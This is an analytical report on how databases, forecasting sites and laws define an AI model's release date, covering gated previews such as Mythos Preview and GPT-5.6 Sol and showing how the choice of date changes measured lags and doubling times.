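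Some models are meant for specialists from the start. According to Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026, two weeks after it began rolling out the ordinary GPT-5.5. Claw Times describes it as a variant trained to be more permissive about security work, such as authorised attacks that test a company's defences. It was available to people protecting critical infrastructure. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is another specialised model for approved users.

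GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber were released in the opposite order to Anthropic's models. Anthropic released the restricted Mythos Preview first, then a related model with safeguards for the public. The public had the ordinary GPT-5.5 first, and approved users then got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that would do more. The release date of GPT-5.5 is therefore in April, not 7 May, though the April release did not give the public everything GPT-5.5-Cyber could do.

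A company can also give approved users access to more of a model's capabilities under the same name. Anyone could use GPT-5.6 Sol from 9 July, but people and organisations in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme could use more of its capabilities for defending systems. Individuals had to verify their identity and request access. Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for biology that would give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its hacking safeguards.

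These arrangements resemble the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they will look different in a database. Anthropic used two names, so its entry takes two rows, one without an open access date, while OpenAI used one name and gets a single row dated 9 July. Anyone who counts the restricted models in such a database will conclude that Anthropic holds back more than OpenAI, but the difference is partly due to naming.

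Test scores can make this worse. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting software flaws, close to Mythos Preview's 74.2%. But OpenAI tested Sol's hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, so the score does not show that the public got Mythos-level hacking on 9 July. Ordinary users could not count on the same performance, because OpenAI's ordinary safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its previous models.

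If a developer intends to keep a model restricted, the most useful record includes the date gated access began and the words "no open access planned". A blank field could mean that nobody has looked up the date, that the developer still intends to open the model, or that it has no such plan. Companies change their minds, as OpenAI did twice with o3, so the record should also include the date of the statement it is based on.

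### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use (Crossmap News, 2026, *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models*), so it has no set end date.

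At the same time, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. The company had moved the start from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the models already on sale would stay available. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

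The two measures are easy to confuse. Nolan's (2026) headline is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, while Johnson's mentions a six-week delay. The six weeks apply to the start of training, which comes well before any release, and the pause on release could end earlier or later than the training does. A reader who saw both headlines could wrongly conclude that Anthropic would release its next model six weeks late.

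The pause doesn't change the release dates of models that the public can already use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model as available to subscribers and developers, so its release still counts. For any newer model that staff are using, the interval between internal use and open access is censored (its end can't be observed) while the pause lasts. Amodei specifically paused general release, so Anthropic may still offer new models to approved partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

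*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. If staff may use the model for other work during the wait, it could have two internal dates, with ordinary use beginning up to two weeks before its use for improving later models. The definition of internal use adopted here takes the earlier date, but someone worried about AI speeding up its own development would want the later one.

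### Arguments over restricted access

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives people time to prepare. If a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, giving it to defenders first lets them fix some of those flaws in advance. Developers also need time to build safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. External testers then spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal method of defeating the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

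*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a talking tree from *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, a few months of restricted access may be useful simply because it gives them more time to respond.

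OpenAI replies that blocking too much is also a security risk, because defenders lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws while attackers carry on with other models, including ones they can download. The strength of this argument depends on which other models attackers can get. It was fairly weak when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, because GPT-5.5, which came out later that month, scored only 47.9% on ExploitBench against 74.2% for Mythos Preview. It became stronger once a second company had a model at about the same level.

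This criticism is strongest against the June withdrawal. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risks beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the shutdown had a factual basis. The government's letter to Anthropic had given no specific details of its concern, so outsiders had little evidence for the government's side.

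David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, held Amodei partly responsible. He said Amodei had come to Washington in April and alarmed everyone by describing Mythos as a kind of cyber weapon, though he conceded there was some truth in the warning. If a company openly announces a dangerous model, as METR would like, the government may therefore also want a say in when the company releases its next one.

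Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's November measures a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Pausing releases alone wouldn't pause research and development, because a company could go on using and improving models that the public can't see. It would lengthen the lag between internal use and open access. Anthropic's delay in pretraining, by contrast, makes its own staff wait for the next model too.

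## Which event do databases, forecasting questions and laws count as release?

When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers in June 2026, anyone keeping a list of AI releases had to decide whether to add it. Research groups, forecasting sites and governments have written relevant rules, but the rules differ, largely because these groups needed dates for different purposes.

### Epoch AI's two dates

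Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models to study trends in how developers build them. Nearly every model has a "publication date", defined as its "publication, announcement, or release date". Under that definition, Sora's date could be 15 February 2024, when its first clips appeared, or 9 December 2024, when subscribers got it.

A loose definition of release is reasonable for studying trends. A ten-month difference in dates hardly shows on a chart of how training has grown over many years, and a model that exists only in a research paper has no day of public access to record. The definition works less well for measuring a lag of a few weeks.

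Some of the dates are also placeholders. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A month-only date can be wrong by up to 16 days and a year-only date by up to 183. In the date column, a model that came out on 15 March looks the same as one that came out on an unknown day in March.

Epoch AI's table of benchmark results has a publication date too, but adds a "version release date" for the particular version. The two usually match. These are some of the rows where they don't:

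| Model | Publication date | Version release date | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Grok-3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 September 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 13 May 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 191 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 15 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | −1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 February 2026 | 27 January 2026 | −6 |

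The differences between the two columns have different causes, so they don't all measure a lag. For o3, the 117 days run from the announcement to public access. For GPT-4o, the 191 days run from the launch of the original model to the release of an updated version, and the public could use GPT-4o throughout. The negative figures for GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 probably arose because a technical paper came out shortly after each model.

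Each score in the table is for a specific version of a model, so it should be dated by that version. The April 2025 version of o3 scores 147 on Epoch's overall index of capability, and plotting that score at the publication date would put it almost four months too early. Epoch estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so using the wrong date for one model can introduce an error as large as the gap that people use such tables to measure.

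### A category for everything except gated access

Epoch AI records separately how people can use each model. Three categories cover models that anyone can download, and differ in what users may do with them. "API access" means that people can use the model through an API, and possibly also through a website or app. "Hosted access (no API)" means that people can use it only through a website or app. "Unreleased" means that the public cannot use the model.

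None of these definitions fits gated access, because they count a model as "unreleased" whether 150 partner organisations use it every day or no outsider has ever used it. Under them, Claude Mythos Preview would have a publication date of 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced it, and would count as unreleased. Both entries would be correct, but they wouldn't show that banks or software companies might already be relying on the model.

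A database can list a release date for an unreleased model. Epoch AI's benchmark table gives Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician a version release date of 8 May 2026, but its access column lists the system as unreleased. Someone who looked only at the date would count the system as released in May.

The access category also has no date of its own. GPT-5.5 is listed with "API access" and a release date of 23 April 2026, but on that day it began reaching paying ChatGPT users, and developers got API access later. The category describes how people could eventually use a model, which may not be how they could use it on the listed date. In the larger database, about 850 models have no access category, so a user can't tell from the record whether those models' dates refer to a paper, an announcement or a product.

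Epoch AI has a stricter rule for the tests it runs itself. It reports these results only for models it can run, which excludes models "only deployed internally". Its examples are Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher. The rule is sensible, since Epoch can't vouch for a test it hasn't run, but it means that a chart of these results leaves out the models with censored intervals, which developers have kept to themselves. Restricted models can still appear among the scores Epoch collects from other sources.

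### What METR means by "public"

METR's rule is to wait until a model is public before publishing a result, yet it added Mythos Preview 31 days after the announcement, when only approved partners could use it. Perhaps METR meant "publicly known", in which case the rule requires only that a model has been announced, even if the public can't use it yet.

The day a model joins METR's chart is a poor substitute for a release date in any case. METR keeps a log of additions, which can be compared with the release dates in Epoch's table:

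| Model | Release | Added by METR | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | −1 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

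METR had early access to GPT-5 and o3, so its results for both were ready at launch. The date for GPT-5 looks like a mistake, since METR's own report on the model is dated 7 August. The page with the log went live only in February 2026, so METR presumably added the older entries retroactively.

A model may also be missing from the chart even though it has been released. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it can't test them all. In May 2026, the chart included Mythos Preview, which its readers couldn't use. METR still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon, although readers could use all three.

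### Forecasting questions

Forecasting sites need more exact rules, because money or points depend on the answer. Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, used much the same wording across its 2025 markets on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The public had to be able to use the model, and the company had to announce it as available to the general public. An open beta or an open waitlist with rolling admission counted, but a closed beta or any other private access did not.

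This rule is close to open access, but its treatment of waitlists can change the release date considerably. Under Polymarket's wording, a trader could have argued that DALL·E 2 was released on 6 April 2022, when OpenAI opened its waitlist. Open access began 175 days later, and people who signed up could wait months to use the model.

Counting a waitlist's opening as release is still practical, because prediction markets need an event that strangers can check. Anyone can see when a sign-up page opens, but outsiders can't observe when the company admits people. The drawback is that a model would count as released even if the company admitted only a handful of people and left everyone else waiting for a year.

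The requirement for an announcement can also change the release date. Bing users had an early version of GPT-4 from February 2023, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI said so until 14 March, so a market on GPT-4 with this wording should have resolved to March. The same reasoning would date GPT-4.1 to its launch, not to its earlier appearance as Quasar Alpha.

Prediction markets usually identify a model by name, and companies can change names. Suppose there had been a market on whether Anthropic would release Claude Mythos to the public by 30 June 2026. After Anthropic made Fable 5 publicly available on 9 June, traders who had bet "yes" could have argued that it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Those who had bet "no" could have pointed to its different name and blocked hacking abilities. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote to settle disputed results, so the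 outcome would have depended on how they interpreted the question.

Some forecasting questions can resolve without the public ever having access to the system. Metaculus, a site where people forecast for points, has a long-running question on when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced the first general AI system. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can settle it. That suits a question about when an ability exists and people know about it, but the resulting date shouldn't go on the same chart as Polymarket's release dates.

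On Manifold, users write their own questions and normally decide the results themselves. Two questions with the same title can therefore resolve to different dates, and anyone using the results as data has to read each question's resolution criteria.

### "Placing on the market" in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties for a general-purpose model depend on when it places the model on the EU market. According to *EU AI Act unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the provider first makes the model available there as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, gave examples in its 2025 guidelines, including offering the model through an API, an app or a website chatbot, as a public download, as a physical copy, or as a copy on a customer's own computers.

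A physical copy or a copy on one customer's computers can count as entering the EU market, even though the public has no access to it. Giving a model to a single European business on commercial terms therefore seems to be enough, even if nobody else in Europe can get it. A launch in the United States doesn't count. The first Sora would have entered the EU market on 28 February 2025, unless OpenAI's earlier programme for artists included Europeans and counted as a commercial activity.

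The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. This applies when a provider uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns that companies can't assume a model is outside the law because it stays in-house.

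It is unclear how far this reaches. A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would plainly affect people's rights. If engineers use one to write part of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, it is debatable whether the model is "essential" to the service. A model that staff use only for research on its successor seems even less likely to be covered. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

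Once a model is on the market, its provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data

Under the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

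One duty under the Act can apply before a model reaches the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. That could happen in the middle of training, months before staff can use the model, so the Commission may know that the model exists long before the public does.

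The market date also determines when the duties begin. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that they have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that day on. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a one-day difference in the market date can move the deadline by two years.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. METR had a checkpoint on 10 July, so OpenAI's staff could probably use some version in July as well. If that use had been essential to a service for Europeans, OpenAI could have argued that it had already placed the model on the market and had until 2027 to comply. Counting internal use can therefore make the law less strict, because a model placed on the market before the cut-off gets a later deadline. There is no sign that OpenAI made this argument.

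The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models before release, restrict access and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier added in September that it could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also relays a report that the Commission would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU. Outsiders must therefore work out a model's European market date from the companies' announcements.

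Mythos Preview tested these rules within months. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the first partners were mainly American companies and that the Commission had tried unsuccessfully for weeks to get access. According to The Decoder, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market.

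The law firm CMS was less certain. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, it pointed out that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. It is unclear whether that covers a model that is blocked in Europe but finds flaws in software located there. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model enters the market.

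Much depends on where the partners were based and how they used the model. If all of them were outside the EU, Caroli's view is the natural one. If even one European company was using Mythos Preview to protect its own systems under a commercial agreement, the Commission's examples suggest that the model was already on the market. By June, Anthropic was extending the programme to organisations in more than fifteen countries, which made such use by a European company more likely.

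### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (text reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53*, 2025). One business customer is a third party, so a developer can deploy a model long before the public gets it.

The definition excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, so sending a checkpoint to METR or the UK's AI Security Institute is not deployment. But Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks like ordinary use.

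Some previews fall between the two. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI viewed the testing period for GPT-5.6 Sol as a temporary step towards wider access. A developer could argue on that basis that the main purpose was evaluation, while the partners might reply that they used the model for their own work. The law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The developer's argument would be hard to defend if a partner paid for the model and used it in its business every day, but a free two-week trial with a feedback form could be judged either way.

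The exemption can also apply to access by far more people than a preview reaches. Visitors to Chatbot Arena used early versions of GPT-4o without individual approval, but they did so to compare models and vote, which a developer could reasonably call evaluation. On this reading, thousands of people trying an unnamed model wouldn't count as deployment, but one company using it for its accounts would.

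The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, covering the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, among other things. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report.

The report must also include the model's "release date", which the law doesn't define. The date is clear if everyone gets the model at once. But if 20 partners get it on 1 March and the public will get it sometime in spring, the report is due by 1 March, before the developer knows the public date. The developer could enter 1 March, a forecast or a statement that it has no plans for a public release. The report needs a release date even for a model like Mythos Preview, which its developer decided not to release generally.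 People who collect these dates will need to check which event each company meant.

A "substantially modified version" of an existing model requires a new report, and large developers must explain how they decide what is substantial. Under such a rule, Google would not need a new report for its June 2025 move from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to an identical stable model. DeepSeek might need one for its official V4-Flash, because it repeated the last phase of the model's training. The legal record could therefore reflect changes in a model more closely than product labels do.

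The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, and that GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10^25, which is below it, though it marks both estimates as speculative. Some well-known models may therefore never need a deployment date under this law. By these estimates, both Grok 4 and GPT-5 would be well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

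Large developers have separate duties for internal use. Their published safety frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" as well as the decision to deploy it. They also send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use. The state may learn from these roughly when a company began relying on a new model, but the public can't look it up because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

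New York's RAISE Act now defines deployment as California's law does. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also repeats California's exemption for evaluation and leaves the release date undefined. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports under the two laws as identical. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From that date, a developer that deploys a model will owe a report under New York's law as well as California's, though the same document should satisfy both.

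### The US executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement for the federal government to examine powerful models early. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model "to other trusted partners", so the period ends when gated access for those partners begins. Several accounts describe the arrangement as access before a public release, but the order doesn't use that phrase.

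Four summaries put the end of the window in four different ways:

| Source | When the government's 30 days end |
|---|---|
| Text of the order | Before release to other trusted partners |
| Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) | Before the public gets access |
| Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* | Before public release |
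| Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* | Before deployment |
| Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) | Before a broader release |

"Deployment" is closest to the text if it is used as California defines it, because partners who use a model are third parties. "A broader release" could mean either event. The other two summaries move the end of the window to a later stage.

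For example, partners got access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and the public on 9 July. Thirty days before 26 June was 27 May, before Trump signed the order, so under the official text the government could have had at most 24 of the 30 days. Thirty days before 9 July was 9 June, a week after he signed it, so a journalist who relied on one of the summaries could conclude that the government had time for a complete review.

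A window that ended at public release would never end for a model like Mythos Preview, because its developer doesn't plan to release it publicly. The order's wording avoids this problem. It also suits the order's focus on hacking, since people can use a model to cause or help prevent damage as soon as the first partners have it.

The date triggers no legal duty. Developers can decline to take part, and by its own terms the order cannot be read to require a licence or approval to release a model. Washington Technology reported that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days.

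Outsiders will find it hard to tell when a window has opened. The arrangement covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The government may share its assessments with developers, but the order doesn't require it to publish a list of the designated models. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the arrangement, and Sol's preview began before that deadline.

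### A preview for 20 approved partners

To compare the rules, suppose a developer announces a powerful new model and gives 20 approved companies access on commercial terms. The companies use it for their ordinary work, and at least one is in the EU. Nobody else can use the model or join a waitlist.

| Definition | Is the preview a release? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, as defined here | No | The developer approves each user |
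| Epoch AI's publication date | Yes | An announcement is enough |
| Epoch AI's access categories | No | The public can't use the model |
| METR's publication policy | Unclear | The model must be "public", but Mythos Preview qualified |
| Polymarket's 2025 wording | No | Private access doesn't count |
| Metaculus' question on general AI | Yes, if the model meets the criteria | A credible announcement is enough |
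| EU AI Act | Probably | One commercial customer in the EU seems sufficient |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, as deployment | Third parties use the model for their own work |
| US executive order | Yes | The order refers to release to trusted partners |

If the 20 companies were only evaluating the model, the preview would not be a deployment in California or New York, and the EU's exemption for testing would probably also apply. If none of the companies were in the EU, the model would not be on the EU market unless the developer's internal use put it there.

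If the developer made no announcement, Epoch would have no event to assign a date to, and the Metaculus question would stay open. But a developer covered by SB 53 can't lawfully keep such a preview secret, because it has to publish its transparency report by the day the partners start using the model. It may redact parts of the report.

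## How much does the choice of date change a measured lag?

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Approved partners got access 42 days later, Anthropic launched the related public model, Fable 5, after 105 days, and Fable 5 came back from its shutdown after 127 days. Choosing among these end dates can triple the measured lag. If only open access to Mythos Preview itself counts, the lag had reached 284 days by 5 December and was still growing.

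### What a later end date adds

Outsiders rarely know when internal use began, but they can work out how much the choice of end date changes the measured lag. Suppose staff had a model for x days before its announcement and the public got it 13 days after. The lag is x days if it ends at the announcement and x + 13 days if it ends at public access, a difference of 13 days whatever x is.

For each of ten models, the table starts from the earliest date that someone could reasonably call the release, then gives the days added by waiting for open access and for one later event.

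| Model | Earliest date | Days added by open access | Days added by a later event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Announcement | 298 | 81 (EU and UK) | 379 |
| DALL·E 2 | Announcement | 175 | 36 (API) | 211 |
| GPT-4 | Bing's waitlist | 35 | 114 (API without a waitlist) | 149 |
| o3 | Announcement | 117 | 7 (Enterprise customers) | 124 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open access | 0 | 111 (official version) | 111 |
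| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open access | 0 | 84 (stable version) | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Announcement | 73 | – | 73 |
| Gemini Ultra | Announcement | 64 | – | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announcement | 13 | – | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Announcement | 13 | – | 13 |

The median total is about 97 days. That is higher than for models in general, because these ten were chosen for their complicated releases. For a model that everyone can use on the day of its announcement, most of these choices make no difference.

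The same number of days also changes a short lag proportionally more than a long one. Adding 13 days to a lag of 10 more than doubles it, but adding 13 to a lag of 200 makes it only 6.5% longer. As companies shorten the time between finishing a model and selling it, a two-week preview makes up more of that time.

Dating models inconsistently distorts comparisons more than dating them all early or all late. Suppose two companies each use a model privately for 40 days, announce it, and release it to the public 60 days later. If a researcher dates the first company's model by its announcement and the second's by its public release, the lags are 40 and 100 days. The second company seems more secretive, though both behaved identically. Using either event for both companies would give equal lags.

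The choice of date also affects how quickly a company seems to bring out new models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon entered Artificial Analysis' index on 30 September, 28 October and 18 November 2026, at intervals of 28 and 21 days. The public got them on 13 October, 10 November and 18 November, at intervals of 28 and 8 days. Google seems to have sped up much more when measured by public access, mostly because Neon, unlike the other two, had no 13-day preview.

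### Doubling times

Measures of progress are especially sensitive to such intervals, because they divide a gain in ability by the time it took. If some quantity grows r-fold in T days, its doubling time is:

doubling time = T ÷ log₂ r

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people on an internet forum tried this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR had not yet published a figure for the new model. One commenter had estimated its horizon from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, and got 34.4 hours, against 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by the same method. That is a 5.7-fold rise. Another commenter noted that 61 days separated the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February from the announcement on 7 April, and calculated:

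61 ÷ log₂ 5.7 = 61 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 24 days

METR's own recent trend was a doubling about every 4.3 months, or 131 days, so this would have been a more than fivefold acceleration.

The formula also works with dates other than 7 April. Internal use of Mythos Preview began 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 reached the public 124 days after that release. The last column repeats the calculation with a smaller rise, explained below.

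| End date in 2026 | Days since Opus 4.6's release | Doubling time, 5.7-fold rise | Doubling time, 3.4-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, internal use | 19 | 8 days | 11 days |
| 7 April, announcement | 61 | 24 days | 35 days |
| 9 June, Fable 5 | 124 | 49 days | 71 days |

The same two scores can give a doubling time of 8 days or 49, depending on the choice of date. Both are much shorter than METR's 131 days, so the choice doesn't affect whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. It does greatly affect an extrapolation to the end of the year. The 268 days from 7 April to 31 December allow about 5 doublings at 49 days each, which would multiply the task length by 32, or about 33 doublings at 8 days each, which would multiply it by an absurd factor of billions.

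A third commenter objected that the calculation compared a public release with something closer to an internal one. Opus 4.6 was on sale on 5 February, but on 7 April only Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff must have had Opus 4.6 before 5 February, and counting from that earlier date would lengthen the interval and make the calculated growth slower.

The objection can be put as a small equation:

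interval between internal dates = interval between public dates − second model's lag + first model's lag

If both models were used internally for the same length of time, the gap between their internal dates equals the gap between their public dates, so either kind of date works as long as it is the same for both. Mythos Preview had 42 days of internal use before its announcement. If Opus 4.6 also had 42 days before its release, its internal use began on 25 December 2025. The internal dates are then 61 days apart, the same as the public dates, and the doubling time is again 24 days.

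Anthropic has not said when internal use of Opus 4.6 began, but the outside tester Apollo Research had a checkpoint on 24 January, at least 31 days before internal use of Mythos Preview started. If staff also had the model by then, which is a reasonable assumption, the doubling time between internal dates is at least 12 days. The 8-day figure has no good interpretation because it is based on the time between customers getting Opus 4.6 and employees getting Mythos Preview.

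Using the 24 February date also pairs a score with the wrong version. Staff received an early version that day, but Anthropic ran the evaluations in its system card on the final snapshot unless it stated otherwise. The two could differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds that the April version partners received was much stronger at hacking than an early internal checkpoint.

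The 49-day figure uses public dates at both ends, so it is the fairest of the three for measuring what the public could use. But Fable 5 is newer and somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, so the rise over those 124 days was probably more than 5.7-fold and the doubling time a little shorter.

The 5.7 figure is doubtful. The commenter who produced it had never published the method, because SWE-bench Verified seems to top out well below 100% and nobody knew where. Near that ceiling, a few extra points can translate into almost any time horizon. The method also assumed that success falls off with task length as steeply for Mythos Preview as it did, on average, for earlier models. It gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 6 hours, only half of METR's measurement of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had also improved greatly on Opus 4.5 in other respects without gaining on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that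 the test was already a poor guide to the time horizon.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, instead estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon from the scores of Anthropic's models, which the consultant read off a chart. The consultant found that these scores closely predicted METR's published horizons, and extended the relationship to Mythos Preview to get 40.3 hours. That is 3.4 times METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the last column of the table uses this ratio.

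The two estimates for Mythos Preview, 34.4 and 40.3 hours, are fairly close. The estimates differ more for the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, which the forum commenter put at 11 hours and the consultant at 5.5. METR could not have confirmed the 34.4 or 40.3 hour figure directly, because the longest task in its collection takes a person 30 hours.

Swapping one estimate of the rise for the other lengthens the doubling time by a little over 40%. Moving the end date from 24 February to 9 June makes the doubling time six and a half times as long. In this example, the date matters much more than the disputed measurement, which was the main subject of the forum discussion.

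### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic measured its own acceleration differently. It combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model, using a modified version of Epoch AI's capability index, and plotted the scores of its best models over time. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at one of the earlier models, and divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up.

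The answer depended heavily on where the lines met. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the slopes:

| Model where the lines meet | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is more dramatic, and the date of Mythos Preview affects it more, because when the lines meet at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the time from that model to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's description of the method mentions release dates, but Mythos Preview had no ordinary release, and the description doesn't give the date Anthropic used.

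The slope allows a rough check. At 67.4 points a year, a model would gain 11.3 points in the 61 days to 7 April, but only 3.5 points in the 19 days to 24 February. One reader of the chart put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a gain of about 8 points, which is slightly closer to 11.3 than to 3.5. Together with the mention of release dates, this makes 7 April the more likely choice, but it is far from proof.

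If Anthropic did date Mythos Preview to 7 April, moving it to the launch date of Fable 5 would halve the later slope to about 33 points a year and cut the ratio from 4.28 to 2.1. Moving it to 24 February would raise the ratio to nearly 14. These figures are approximate because they assume the later line runs straight from one model to the other.

The other ratio changes less. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview was announced and 92 days before Mythos Preview was used internally, so using the internal date shortens the later period by about a third. With Opus 4.6, it shortens the period by more than two thirds. Changing a single date affects a slope less when the period is longer, which is a good reason to prefer 1.86 to 4.28 when a headline has room for only one.

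According to the commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If so, Mythos Preview is too far to the right on the chart compared with the earlier models, which makes the later slope too gentle.

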